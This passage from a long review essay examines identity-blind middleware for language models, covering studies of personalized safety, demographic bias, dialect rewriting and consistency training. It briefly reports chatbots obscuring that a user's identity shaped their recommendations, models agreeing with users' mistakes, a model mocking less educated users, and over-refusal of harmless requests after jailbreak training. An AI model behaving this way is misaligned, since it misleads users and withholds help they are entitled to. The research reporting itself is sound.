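| Finance | GPT-5 | 5.04 | 5.76 | 3.22 | 0.75 |
| Finance | Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.62 | 5.36 | 2.86 | 0.89 |
| Finance | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.91 | 5.60 | 3.04 | 0.71 |
| Health | GPT-5 | 5.08 | 5.36 | 3.03 | 1.32 |
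| Health | Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.98 | 5.12 | 2.82 | 1.44 |
| Health | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.06 | 5.33 | 2.88 | 1.32 |

When the judge had information about who was asking, safety scores fell from about 5 ("safe") to about 3 ("somewhat unsafe") for high-vulnerability users and rose slightly for low-vulnerability users.

The last column comes from a second experiment, in which the researchers added one, three or five facts from the profile to the question and had the models answer again. Adding five facts narrowed the gap between context-blind and context-aware scores from about 1.7–2.2 points to 0.7–1.4, a reduction of roughly half to three-fifths in finance but only a little over a third in health. Context-aware scores rose from about 3 to almost 4. Some of the narrowing may also have come from lower context-blind scores, since the judge could read the added facts in the question.

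The second experiment is closer to a test of middleware because it changes what the answering model receives. It added facts rather than deleting them, but its results suggest that deleting five relevant facts from a vulnerable user's question could lower the answer's safety score by up to about one point. A real filter would keep some of those facts, and the researchers did not test one.

Kempermann and colleagues also asked professionals to rank 14 personal details by how much they matter for safe advice. Income, debt and savings came first in finance, while health, age and family situation ranked high in most health topics. Gender made the top five for diet and for family care. Religion and ethnicity did not make the top five for any of the eight topics, so a filter that removed them would probably lose less safety information than one that removed age or family situation. A fixed list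 would suit some topics better than others, because the professionals agreed closely about debt (Kendall's W of 0.84, where 1 means complete agreement) but hardly at all about substance use (0.15).

Regular users of language models ranked the same details by how likely they would be to mention them. Their top five and the professionals' top five shared an average of 4.5 details for health and 3.75 for finance. If people do what they say, they volunteer much of the information that a careless filter would harm them by deleting.

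The size of the drop in scores is uncertain. No human experts checked o3's ratings, and the model's instructions allowed it to subtract a point for high-vulnerability users and add one for low-vulnerability users. That rule could account for part of the two-point drop.

### Real conversations about health

Invented profiles can't show how often a user's circumstances make ordinary advice unsafe. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, studied conversations donated by 1,252 ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, including 15,555 about health. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored these health conversations using a lightly adapted version of Kempermann and colleagues' instructions, and each conversation took the score of its least safe answer. When scored in isolation, between 20.6% and 26.3% of the conversations in each country received a 3 or lower, a score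 the researchers call high-risk.

In 5,657 of the 15,555 conversations, the users (427 people) had revealed lasting details about themselves, such as a chronic illness, in earlier chats. When the judge scored these conversations again with a profile built from those details, the high-risk share rose from 29.3% to 44.9%, and by 13 to 17 percentage points in each country. Of the conversations that had seemed safe in isolation, 25.8% became high-risk. These figures do not apply to the full set, because the smaller group was riskier even before the judge saw the profiles.

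In one case, ChatGPT recommended heavy lifting to someone who had had small-intestine surgery. In another, it encouraged a user to get closer to a relative who had abused them in childhood. The high-risk share rose most in conversations about fitness and lifestyle, by 26 to 30 points.

Conversations considered in isolation varied little in risk by age or, outside Nigeria, by gender. With the profiles added, conversations by users aged 36 or over were 1.46 times as likely to move into the high-risk band as those by users aged 18 to 25. In Brazil, 22.8% of women's conversations became high-risk, compared with 12.0% of men's. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella attribute these differences to what each group had disclosed rather than to how ChatGPT treated them. Middleware that gave everyone the same answer could therefore pass a test of equal treatment and still leave older users at greater risk.

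The context-aware instructions were longer and included the same one-point adjustment for vulnerability, which could have lowered the scores. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella reply that the judge also rated harm as more likely and more severe, and the answers' warnings as less adequate, on scales that had not changed. This only partly answers the concern, because the judge gave those ratings after reading the same profile and a request to look for vulnerabilities. Giving the judge a different user's profile would show how much of the drop comes from having any profile at all.

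The figures also don't measure what a filter would lose, because the study didn't test one. In the high-risk cases that Roy Chowdhury and Garimella examined, the user had usually already mentioned the relevant fact, in the same conversation or an earlier one. Some of those facts may never have reached the model, but in other cases the model had the fact and still gave unsafe advice. Deleting a fact does no further harm if the model would not have used it anyway.

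### Giving context to the model or withholding it

*Personalized Safety in LLMs* (Wu, Sun and colleagues) compared answers from six models with and without the user's details, using 14,000 scenarios on subjects such as health, money and relationships. The average safety score was 2.8 out of 5 without the details and 4.0 with them. The comparison withheld all the details, which a filter with a relevance check would not do. One of the three parts of the score also measured how well an answer fitted the user, which put models without the details at a disadvantage.

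An assistant could instead ask the user for the information it needs. Wu and colleagues built a system that asks an average of 2.7 questions before answering, and it improved safety scores by 31.6%. Middleware used with such a system has to take into account what the assistant has just asked. Otherwise it could delete "I'm 17" from the user's reply to a question about their age.

Models rarely ask for missing information about the user unless prompted to. In *When Seeing Overrides Knowing*, Sun, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave eight models pictures with questions about them and hid the user's profile. The models answered directly 86% to 99% of the time, and none scored above 2.6 out of 5 for safety. A language model had written the profiles to make a generic answer as risky as possible. For example, if a picture showed peanuts and the question was about food, the profile had to include a severe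 nut allergy. The scores therefore measure how safely models answer in high-risk cases, but not how common those cases are.

Many models do not act on a user's profile even when they have it. In *Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?*, Kim and colleagues (2025) gave 18 models profiles that listed medical conditions or criminal records, along with requests that would be harmless from most people but risky from the user described, such as a pregnant user's request to buy beer. On average, the models refused 18.6% of these requests, compared with 18.4% when the profile instead described someone such as a healthy man with no criminal record.

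The difference between the two rates, Youden's J, is only 0.002, so the average model would have made almost as many appropriate refusals without the profiles. The loss would have been larger for GPT-4o, whose J was about 0.12, and much larger for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at about 0.33. Claude's J rose to 0.58 when In and colleagues had it first list what it should avoid telling the user. The better a model uses personal information, the more protection a filter can remove. The comparison is approximate because there were 1,507 risky requests but only 429 harmless ones.

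When a user with depression asks to buy the ingredients for a margarita, In and colleagues count refusal as the right response. Many people would call that discrimination against an adult making a legal purchase. Personal details can also make a model less cautious. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026) warns that stored context can lead models to mistake harmful requests for legitimate ones.

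### When only the label changes

Omar, Soffer and colleagues (2025) tested whether identity affects medical recommendations when the clinical facts stay the same. They gave nine models 1,000 emergency department cases, each in 32 versions with different social and demographic labels, and collected more than 1.7 million outputs. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* summarizes the results. The models more often recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments for patients labelled as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. They recommended mental health assessments about six to seven times as often for some LGBTQIA+ groups as for other patients. They also recommended advanced imaging more often for high-income patients than for low- and middle-income patients with the same clinical details.

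Neither clinical reasoning nor medical guidelines supported these differences. More care can be harmful, since unnecessary procedures carry risks. The pattern also extends to models from China. In *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, responses from Alibaba's Qwen suggested that women needed less pain medication.

The labels in Omar and colleagues' study described patients, who are not necessarily the people using the model. But when someone asks an assistant about their own symptoms, the patient is also the user. In that case, deleting an irrelevant label before the model answers would remove this kind of bias, although the study did not test this.

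### How one cue can inform and distort

A model may respond to a label the same way whether the label provides real evidence or only evokes a stereotype. Suppose a symptom indicates a serious illness in 5% of older users and 0.5% of younger ones, and an assistant should recommend urgent care whenever the chance exceeds 2%. If a fifth of the people who ask are older, the average chance is 1.4%. An assistant that is given the user's age recommends urgent care to older users. An assistant without that information has a personalization bias of zero, but it recommends urgent care to nobody, including the older users who are seriously ill.

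Now suppose the illness is equally common in two ethnic groups, but the model has learned from biased records to assume 5% for one group and 0.5% for the other. Deleting ethnicity corrects the mistake. A counterfactual pair would show a difference between groups in both examples. An auditor needs evidence from outside the model about how common the illness is in each group to tell which difference is justified.

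The same detail can improve one part of an answer and make another worse. A homeless patient with diabetes may have nowhere to keep insulin cold, and the treatment plan should account for that. But homelessness is no reason to recommend a mental health assessment to someone with a broken wrist. A filter that deletes mentions of homelessness prevents the unnecessary assessment, but it also removes the clue that a patient may be unable to store insulin.

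Sometimes a filter can replace an identity label with the fact that affects the answer. If a user writes "I'm Muslim and fasting for Ramadan" and asks when to take diabetes medicine, the filter could write that the user is not eating or drinking between dawn and sunset this month. The model could then adjust the timing, although it might still guess the user's religion. If the user writes only "I'm Muslim", the filter can't make this substitution without assuming that the user fasts, so it would be safer to ask about meals.

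*PSG-Agent* (2025) describes a safety layer that, unlike identity-blind middleware, builds a profile of the user from their messages and chat history. It then gives each request a risk score from 0 to 100. Depending on the score, it allows the request, allows it with safeguards, refuses but offers an alternative, or refuses outright.

A provider could combine the two approaches by having a separate checker read the original message. The answering model would receive only the cleaned message and an instruction from the checker, such as to begin with a warning about eating disorders, so it would get little other information about the user. But the checker could have the same biases that Omar and colleagues found, and it would need access to sensitive information. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella suggest keeping profiles that contain such information on the user's device, letting them expire or leaving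 them under the user's control.

### Protecting minors

Identity-blind processing conflicts most clearly with current practice on age. ChatGPT's restrictions for minors depend on an estimate of the user's age, which is based partly on the age the user states. If a filter deletes "I'm 15" before the age estimator processes the message, the provider loses some of its best evidence of the user's age.

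Running the estimator on the original message avoids this problem, but the provider still has to decide what age information to pass to the answering model. If it passes none, it can still restrict content for the whole account, but the model can't adapt its weight-loss advice to a 17-year-old. An "under 18" marker would let the model do so without revealing the user's exact age or school. Minors and adults who typed the same question would then get different answers by design, so equal treatment would apply only within each age group.

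Age estimates will sometimes be wrong. Suppose 100 of 1,000 users are minors, and an estimator flags 90% of the minors and 5% of the adults. It would flag 90 minors and 45 adults, so a third of the flagged users would be adults. A wrongly flagged adult can't correct the mistake in the chat if the filter deletes "I'm 34", so they need another way, such as an age check in the account settings.

The estimator would also miss ten minors. If one of them mentions being 15, that may be the provider's best chance to notice that the user is a minor. Middleware should therefore send the estimator any sign that a user is under 18, even when the question has nothing to do with age. It can still remove the age from the text sent to the answering model, as long as the model receives the marker for minors separately.

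## Personalization and the user's own voice

Middleware that hides who users are can also hide how they write and how they want an assistant to talk to them. A message can show what the user wants answered, what tone, length and difficulty they want in the answer, and how they want to sound in any text they will keep. The same rewrite can improve the substance of the answer while making its style less suited to the user and the text less like the way they want to sound.

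### Editing a letter written in dialect

Suppose a user who writes African American English (AAE) wants help with a letter to an aunt. The user writes, "Just fix the spelling, don't explain nothing", and the letter reads, "Mama be askin about you evry Sunday. She miss you."

If middleware translates the whole message into Standard American English (SAE), the request becomes "Please fix only the spelling and don't explain anything", which does no harm. But the letter becomes "Mama asks about you every Sunday. She misses you." The assistant finds nothing to correct and returns it. The aunt gets an accurate letter that doesn't sound like the person who wrote it, and the assistant can't restore the voice because it never received the original. If the rewriter drops "don't explain nothing" as unimportant, the assistant may also add a paragraph about every change.

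Middleware should therefore translate the request and leave the letter unchanged. The model then receives the dialect in the letter, so this task can't be identity-blind. If the user also asks whether Mama can take her pills with grapefruit juice, the middleware can translate that question and send it to a fresh copy of the model that never receives the letter.

Even if a user's text reaches the assistant unaltered, the assistant may still change its dialect. In tests for *LLMs Silently Correct African American English*, five of six models favored a standard English continuation of a text in African American English (AAE) over an equally valid one in AAE.

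### Restyling a neutral answer

Identity-Robust Generation, the framework by Zhang and colleagues, has an optional third stage that adapts the pitch of the neutral answer from the first two. It works as follows:

1. A language model receives the question, the neutral answer and the user's stated identity, with an instruction to change only the style of presentation.
2. A check compares the meaning of the restyled answer with that of the neutral one.
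3. If the meaning has changed, the user gets the neutral answer.

The order matters because the identity comes in only after the model has settled the content. The check still has to be strict. In the paper's illustration, the neutral answer to a question about the euro says that twenty European Union countries use it, while the version for a high school student says that most Western and Central European countries do. The student version drops the number and adds a generalization, but the diagram shows it passing the check.

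To test the third stage, Zhang and colleagues restyled answers for a high school student and for someone with a PhD. They measured personalization as the absolute difference between the two versions' Flesch–Kincaid grades, which estimate how many years of US schooling a reader needs to understand a text. They compared three setups on TruthfulQA, MMLU-Pro and AmbigQA: a plain prompt that stated the identity, the same prompt with an instruction to adapt the style, and the full framework.

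Plain prompting had little effect on the reading level, except on TruthfulQA. The style instruction changed it more but also raised personalization bias on TruthfulQA and AmbigQA, so asking for a different tone affected the substance of the answers. The framework adapted the reading level while keeping bias low on all three benchmarks.

However, the adaptation was small. The scale on the results chart ends at 0.6 of a school grade, while a PhD takes many years of study beyond high school. Reading level can also shift when nobody asks for it. Van Koevering and Field found that hedged requests tended to get plainer responses than direct ones. An absolute difference also doesn't show which user got the simpler text, and no students were asked whether the answers were easier to follow.

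The benchmark answers also contained little for the check to catch. For the multiple-choice questions, the model only had to give an option number and a brief reason. Simplifying a long answer about a medicine leaves more room for error, because it could remove a phrase such as "unless you are pregnant". The check would have to detect omissions as well as changes.

### Whether restyling by group brings stereotypes back

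Zhang and colleagues chose reading level because it plausibly varies with education, and avoided guessing at tastes that might reinforce stereotypes. But education is only a proxy for what a reader knows. A high school student who enters physics competitions may want a more technical explanation of gravity than a historian with a PhD would. It is hard to think of a way to adapt style to a reader's religion or race that wouldn't rest on a stereotype.

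A check on meaning offers little protection here, because restyling can make an answer condescending without changing any facts. Poole-Dayan and colleagues found that Claude Opus sometimes mocked less educated users or imitated broken English. If the third stage restyled a neutral answer that way, the result could still pass the check.

Recommendations are riskier still because there is no neutral answer to compare them against. Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues (2024), in *Stereotype or Personalization?*, found that several popular chatbots gave racially stereotyped recommendations for four American racial groups, whether users revealed their identity deliberately or through indirect cues. When users asked whether their identity had influenced the recommendations, the responses obscured that influence. Zhang and colleagues exclude opinions and recommendations from their study, partly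 because the best answer may depend on who is asking.

A safer version of the third stage would use people's stated preferences instead of the groups they belong to. The first two stages already leave in requests such as "explain it simply" and "use bullet points", because these are not identities. Everyone who asks for a simple explanation would get one, including PhD holders, who wouldn't have to hide their degrees.

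### Being understood in dialect and being answered in it

Blaschke, Purschke and colleagues (2024), in *What Do Dialect Speakers Want?*, surveyed 327 speakers of German dialects and related regional languages. Of these, 71% would find a voice assistant useful if it understood their dialect, but only 48% wanted one that answered in it. For chatbots, the figures were 52% and 34%. Most (59%) opposed spellcheckers for their dialect, and some said they wanted their writing to match local pronunciation and word choice exactly.

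An accurate hidden translation of the user's question could meet the most popular of these wishes. A tool that standardizes the user's own writing would do what most respondents rejected. The respondents were volunteers, and about a third were active in preserving their dialect, so the percentages may not hold for German dialect speakers in general. Opinions also varied by region, with 87% of Swiss respondents wanting assistants that understand dialect.

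The closest evidence on AAE comes from *My LLM might Mimic AAE*, in which Sandoval, Acquaye and colleagues (2025) described everyday situations to 104 Black Americans, including a customer service chat, an email and a text message. For each situation, participants chose whether the model should always use standard English, always use AAE, detect and match the user's language, or let the user switch. They could also say they had no preference.

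Most answers favored either standard English or a switch the user controls. Participants leaned toward standard English in formal situations, especially email, and were more open to AAE in casual ones. Automatic detection was more acceptable for text messages than elsewhere. These preferences are a problem for any system that infers a user's dialect and adapts its replies without asking.

Sandoval and colleagues also had 228 Black Americans judge continuations of AAE texts, some by people and some by models, on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree). When asked whether interview transcripts contained features of AAE, raters gave a score of 0.18 to people's speech and 1.18 to GPT-4o mini's text. Sandoval and colleagues conclude that the models' AAE was about as authentic as the transcripts, but acknowledge that the scores could also mean the models overdid it. Raters mostly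 disagreed that the models' text mocked Black speech, but Llama 3's continuations of tweets scored 0.14 for mockery, compared with −0.79 for the human originals.

### Reactions to assistants that use the user's dialect

People's reactions while using an assistant can differ from what they say in a survey. In *Not Like Us, Hunty*, Basoah, Reinecke and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment with 498 speakers of AAE and 487 speakers of queer slang. Participants watched two short videos and answered hard questions about details, such as the color of a woman's watch. One assistant offered help in standard English and the other in the participant's own variety. For each question, participants could use the assistant's response or work out the answer themselves.

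The table covers the roughly 400 people in each group who noticed the difference in language. The effect sizes are Cohen's d, which measures a difference in units of standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

| Measure | AAE speakers | Queer slang speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Use of the suggestions | Higher with standard English (0.12) | No significant difference |
| Trust | Higher with standard English (0.19) | No significant difference |
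| Satisfaction | Higher with standard English (0.20) | No significant difference |
| Frustration | Lower with standard English (0.21) | Lower with standard English (0.25) |
| Sense of a social presence | No significant difference | Higher with queer slang (0.23) |
| Overall preference | Standard English (0.44) | No significant difference |

The comments help explain the split. Some AAE speakers found the AAE assistant relatable, but others called it unnatural or disrespectful, and one objected to such language from a system whose programmers might not be Black. Queer slang speakers made far more positive comments about their assistant, though some complained that nobody uses slang so constantly. Basoah and colleagues suggest that AAE is more closely tied to family and childhood than queer slang, which people usually learn later.

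The experiment was narrow. The suggestions left out the answers, so participants were judging little more than an opening phrase. GPT-4 had translated these phrases into AAE or written them in the style of queer celebrities, which may explain the complaints about exaggeration. Questions about the color of a watch are also the kind of task for which many of Sandoval and colleagues' participants would have chosen standard English.

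In *Finding A Voice*, Finch, Paek and colleagues (2025) separated content from style much as Zhang and colleagues did in their third stage. They had three models translate chatbot replies from standard English into light, medium or heavy AAE, so that the dialect couldn't influence the content. AAE speakers often rated the written AAE chatbots below the standard English one, and De Timmerman and colleagues summarize the results as showing that ratings fell as AAE features became denser. Spoken chatbots did better when they combined an African American voice with light AAE. One reason may be that the written versions relied heavily on respelling words to imitate pronunciation, which is unnecessary in speech.

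An assistant that replies in AAE to users who write in AAE would therefore displease many of them. Standard English is a reasonable default for answers to factual questions, as long as users can change it. These findings don't justify changing the wording of users' messages.

### Writing help that makes people sound alike

In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) measured how autocomplete affects a writer's voice. They asked 60 people in India and 58 in the United States to write in English about a favorite food, a public figure and a festival, and to email a boss asking for leave. About half got suggestions from GPT-4o.

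The suggestions made Indian and American texts more alike, raising their average similarity from 0.48 to 0.54, where 1 is the maximum. They moved Indian writing toward unassisted American writing more than they moved American writing toward unassisted Indian writing. Significance tests on these scores overstate the certainty because they treat thousands of pairs of texts as independent, although each text appears in many pairs.

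A classifier that guessed the writer's country gives clearer evidence. Its accuracy fell from 90.6% to 83.5% when writers had suggestions, and from 82.9% to 60.0% on the emails alone. Always guessing "India" would have been right for 55% of the assisted emails, so the classifier could detect little difference between the countries' emails. Corrected grammar doesn't explain the drop well, because the suggestions didn't significantly reduce errors in the Indian texts.

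The content changed too. One participant writing without suggestions described worshipping the goddess Laxmi at Diwali and lighting earthen lamps, while another who had suggestions wrote of family gatherings and "joyous celebrations". The first festival GPT-4o suggested was always Christmas.

When Barker and Kazakov rewrote theme park reviews, they counted it as a success if a classifier became worse at identifying the reviewer's country. A similar drop is a loss when an assistant helps someone write an email or a letter, because that text goes out under the writer's name, whereas nobody needs the neutral wording of a question once the assistant has answered it.

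### Treating a dialect as a defect

The strongest objection to standardizing questions is that it treats one group's English as normal and everyone else's as a fault to repair. For *Should AI Mimic People?*, Basoah, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) interviewed 13 Black Americans and watched each write a message to a best friend in their usual style. Participants described automatic corrections as hurtful, especially red lines under Black names they knew were spelled correctly. One said of such software, "just because it doesn't understand it doesn't mean it's wrong". When ChatGPT continued the messages in a similar voice, one participant called the result "almost disrespectful".

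Several of the same participants also valued help with professional emails and job applications, and one said autocorrect helped her parents, who are not native English speakers, deal with business vendors. The study had 13 participants, many of them recruited through the lead researcher's networks, so it shows a range of reactions but not how common each one is.

Standardizing also has practical drawbacks for the people whose language it changes. Suppose a translator mistranslates 2% of AAE messages and passes SAE messages through untouched. Someone who sends 500 messages a year in AAE would have ten mistranslated. They would also wait longer than an SAE speaker for every answer, and pay more if the service charges for the extra computation. Sending everyone's messages through the translator would equalize the delay and the charge, but probably not the error rate.

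Defenders of middleware can reply that AAE speakers are already at a disadvantage without it. On Lin and colleagues' reasoning questions, GPT-4o was 11.6 percentage points less accurate in AAE than in SAE. If translation closed that gap and spoiled 2% of answers, AAE speakers would be much better off on average. Middleware would also take over the work of adapting their language so that software will understand them, which research cited by Sandoval and colleagues shows AAE speakers often do and find frustrating and alienating.

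A hidden translation also leaves the user's message on the screen in AAE, with no red line under it. This answers the complaint about hurtful corrections, provided the middleware never changes text that the user will keep. It doesn't fully answer the complaint about defects, because the system would still depend on translating AAE. Developers might also feel less pressure to build models that understand AAE directly.

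### Silent, visible and optional rewriting

Silent rewriting takes no effort from the user and avoids the discomfort of a visible correction. But if the translator changes a recurring chest pain into a current one, the user sees a strange answer and can't find out why. Silent rewriting is also hard to reconcile with Kantharuban and colleagues' argument that chatbots should disclose when a user's identity has influenced a recommendation. Hiding an identity is different from using one, but in both cases the user needs to know what the system did to judge the answer.

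Users can catch such mistakes if they can see and edit the rewrite. But showing them a corrected version of their message could cause the same hurt as a red underline. It would be better to ask what they meant, with a question such as "Does your chest hurt now, or does it hurt often?" The middleware could show a question only when two readings would lead to different advice, so users wouldn't have to approve every message.

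Letting people reject changes doesn't guarantee that they keep their own voice. In a study by Agarwal and colleagues, participants rejected almost nine in ten suggestions, yet about half of the Indian participants' finished text still came from GPT-4o. One person Basoah and colleagues interviewed said users may assume the software knows better than they do. A user who sees a polished translation next to the original might accept it for the same reason, even if it is wrong.

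An opt-in setting respects choice most directly, and it fits the wish for control that Sandoval and colleagues found. Their survey asked about the language of the model's output, though, so it is only indirect evidence about rewriting a user's questions. But people who don't turn the setting on will keep getting unequal answers, and they may not know they need it. Users see only their own answers, so someone who writes in AAE may never learn that the same question in SAE would get a better one.

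An opt-out setting would protect those users by default, if the provider explained it plainly and let them view the translated text on request. In either case, the middleware must not pass the user's choice to the model, because a note that a user has turned on dialect translation would reveal much of what the translation was meant to hide.

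## Making the model ignore identity without changing the user's words

Developers can leave users' messages intact and change the model instead. They can train it to answer the same way with and without an identity cue, or edit its internal activity as it runs to change how it responds to the cue. Either way, the model still receives everything the user typed, including a letter in dialect or a mention of pregnancy. However, neither method guarantees equal answers, whereas giving the model identical text would.

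### Training a model on its own clean answers

Consistency training teaches a model to respond to a prompt with an irrelevant cue as it would respond without the cue. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, used it to make models less likely to agree with users' mistakes. Applied to the question about unexplained weight loss, it would work as follows:

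1. The developer pairs a clean prompt with a version that contains the cue, such as the question in SAE and the same question in AAE.
2. The original model answers the clean prompt.
3. Training adjusts the model so that it gives this answer to the version with the cue.

*Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) writes the objective, which training tries to make as small as possible, as:

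L(θ) = −sum of log π_θ(y | x)

The sum covers every prompt x that contains a cue. y is the original model's answer to the matching clean prompt, and π_θ(y | x) is the probability that the model with current parameters θ gives that answer to x. The original model generates the answers used for training, so people don't have to write ideal ones.

Irpan and colleagues also tried matching the model's internal activations instead of its answers. This version minimizes the average of ‖h_θ(x) − h_0(x_clean)‖² over layers and text positions, where h_θ is the activation in the model being trained and h_0 is the activation in the original model. Training was unstable when they matched every position, so they matched only the closing words that both prompts share. This would suit a cue placed before a question, such as "I am a senior citizen", but would suit dialect less well, since an AAE message and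 its translation may share few closing words.

In the sycophancy test, the user suggested a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question. Gemma 2 2B resisted the suggestion 49% of the time before training and 64% after activation training. Across four Gemma models and Gemini 2.5 Flash, activation training and training on answers reduced sycophancy about equally well, and training on answers did not lower accuracy on ordinary questions.

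None of these experiments involved identity cues. A later comparison of four methods, *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026), also focused on sycophancy and attempts to bypass safety training. *Information-Consistent Language Model Recommendations through Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2025) applied a related method to identity. As a case study, it trained a small Llama 3 model to make more consistent job recommendations across prompts that differed only in gender. The most detailed test of related methods on identity covers both race and gender.

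### Training on pairs that differ in race or gender

In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) built 2,582 counterfactual pairs that differed only in a stated race (Black or White) or gender. A language model labelled 1,737 pairs invariant, meaning both versions should get the same answer, and 379 dependent, meaning the answer should differ. For the other 466, either approach was acceptable.

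Demir and colleagues started with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model fine-tuned on conversations that mentioned no people. They then applied reinforcement learning, in which a separate reward model scores the answers and training favors those with high scores. This made the answers more helpful but also more biased. Eloundou and colleagues, however, had found that bias shrank during reinforcement learning in OpenAI's models. The results may differ because Demir and colleagues' model started with little bias to reduce.

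The reward model was part of the problem. It scored identical answers higher when the prompt mentioned a White person rather than a Black person in 69.0% of comparisons, and a man rather than a woman in 73.8%. A constant preference like this doesn't affect training, because training only compares answers to the same prompt. But the reward model also scored answers slightly higher when they were paired with the prompt they were written for, which teaches a model to tailor its answers to race and gender.

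Demir and colleagues tested four ways to counteract this:

| Method | What it does during training | Typical remaining failure |
|---|---|---|
| Response Matching | Penalizes differences in next-word probabilities between the two prompts | Answers start alike, then drift apart |
| Reward Symmetrization | Averages each answer's score under both prompts | Whole paragraphs of unrequested comments about race or gender |
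| Reward Expectation Matching | Pulls together the average scores of the two sets of answers | Advice framed around identity, and changes in substance |
| Transformed Reward Expectation Matching | Does the same, but scores both sets under the same prompt | Mostly disclaimers and unrequested comments |

The last method minimizes:

½(E[r(x, y)] − E[r(x, τ(y′))])² + ½(E[r(x′, y′)] − E[r(x′, τ(y))])²

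Here x and x′ are the two prompts, y and y′ are the model's answers to them, r is the reward and E is the average over many answers. The function τ swaps words such as "she" and "he", so that the reward model can score an answer written for a man against one written for a woman, both under the woman's prompt. Any tendency to give higher scores under one prompt then cancels out.

Three language models served as judges and rated this method's answers the most even-handed. Ordinary reinforcement learning did worst on all four of their criteria. However, the judges' agreement was only fair, and the methods slowed the growth of bias but did not stop it.

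Response Matching also did well when the model had to pick an option but less well on open questions, so an audit that used only multiple-choice questions could miss differences in the advice users get. For example, when asked how to reach a savings goal, a model trained this way told a White user to diversify their income and pay off debt, but referred a Black user to churches and community groups for savings programs and loan assistance.

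The study covers only stated race and gender, and its word swaps don't handle names or dialect. A fix for stated attributes may not work for dialect, because Tonneau and colleagues found that stated attributes and dialect affect answers quite differently.

### Stripped prompts as a training signal

Removing identity cues from messages can also help train a model, even if the deployed model always receives the original messages. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) turned Anthropic's published principles for its Claude models into 329 separately scored criteria. A grader can score most of these from the response alone, but not sycophancy or discrimination, because praise may be deserved and a low rating may be fair.

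For these, the grader builds a counterfactual. Suppose a user writes, "I'm a retired professor and I really like this poem. How good is it?" The audit would work like this:

1. A language model rewrites the conversation without the user's identity, status or opinion: "How good is this poem?" It copies the poem character for character.
2. A fresh copy of the model being audited answers the rewritten version.
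3. The grader compares the substance of the two answers and scores the difference from 0 (none that matters) to 4 (little in common).

The rewriter's instructions, which resemble the relevance check in Identity-Robust Generation, require it to keep identity information that bears on the task, such as medical risk factors, accessibility needs or legal rights. They also forbid replacing an opinion with its opposite, since that would introduce a new bias. A rewriting mistake in this method distorts one training score, whereas in middleware it changes the question the model answers.

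A single comparison proves little, so Gaebler and colleagues tell the grader not to guess why the answers differ, and they rely on averages over many comparisons.

They then picked the highest-scoring answer to each training prompt and fine-tuned three models on the results: Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B. Before they adjusted the scores, Gemma had ranked sycophantic answers higher, even though the principles it was applying discourage sycophancy. Penalizing sycophancy substantially reduced how much the models' ratings of a text depended on whether users said they liked or disliked it. This held for all three models and for a type of text left out of training.

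The evidence on gender is less direct. The researchers altered preference data so that it increasingly favored stereotyped job recommendations. Models trained with ordinary reward models picked up the bias, while those trained with the scored criteria changed little. Gaebler and colleagues attribute this to the criteria rather than to a penalty based on stripped prompts. The discrimination score measures how much an answer changes, not which group benefits, so it can't directly reward stereotypes. Their study supports using stripped prompts to reduce deference to users' opinions, but it doesn't show whether penalizing the discrimination score would make answers more equal.

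### Whether a model could learn to ignore too much

Invariance training could make a model ignore details that matter for safety. Irpan and colleagues warn that a model might learn to disregard too much, and their results include a possible example. Training Gemini 2.5 Flash to resist jailbreaks cut the success rate of one set of attacks from 67.8% to 2.9%, but it also made the model answer substantially fewer harmless requests that looked harmful. Part of that drop came from how the researchers chose the final version of the model, and milder settings caused a smaller drop.

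Consistency training also depends on the clean answer being a good one. If a developer created a clean prompt by deleting the age and illness of the 17-year-old with anorexia in Kempermann and colleagues' example, training would teach the model to recommend regular weighing even when she mentions both. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* cites a related finding by Africa and Mani (2026) that consistency training can worsen problems a model already has.

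A developer can reduce the risk by training the model to respond the same way only where identity should not affect the answer. In a second experiment, Demir and colleagues applied their methods only to the invariant pairs and used ordinary training for the dependent pairs, such as those where race or gender changed a health or risk assessment. The quality of answers to dependent prompts stayed close to its starting level with the new methods but fell with ordinary training alone. The models trained with the new methods also used demographic information about as much as the ordinarily trained model did.

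However, on a separate multiple-choice test about law and employment, the model trained with Transformed Reward Expectation Matching did worse than the ordinarily trained model on questions where groups should be treated differently. Its yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan, were no less biased.

This is weak evidence about safety, because only 87 of the dependent pairs came from a health benchmark and none of the scores measured harm. The pairs also varied only race and gender, which professionals in Kempermann and colleagues' study mostly ranked below age, health and family situation. A developer would need to test those details separately, for example by checking whether the model still changes its advice about a medicine when the user is pregnant. Mistakes are also harder to notice than with middleware, because a model that has learned to ignore a detail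 leaves no rewritten message for an operator to compare with the original.

### Changing internal activations

Activation steering changes a model's behavior without retraining. As the model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, and steering adds a fixed list to them. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* computed this addition from 7,000 pairs of tweets and their SAE translations. For each layer, the researchers averaged the difference between the activations for AAE and SAE, which gave a direction v pointing from SAE toward AAE. They then changed the activations h in four layers:

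h′ = h + β·w·v

The weight w is larger for layers that matter more to the model's preference between dialects, and β sets the overall strength. To find those layers, the researchers scrambled the AAE features in a text, restored the original activations one layer at a time, and measured how the model's preference changed.

The audit covered six models with 14 to 70 billion parameters. One measure, conditional Dialect Group Invariance (cDGI), checks whether a model labels a tweet's sentiment the same way in both dialects:

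cDGI = P(label for AAE = label for SAE | label for AAE = label for AAE translated back from SAE)

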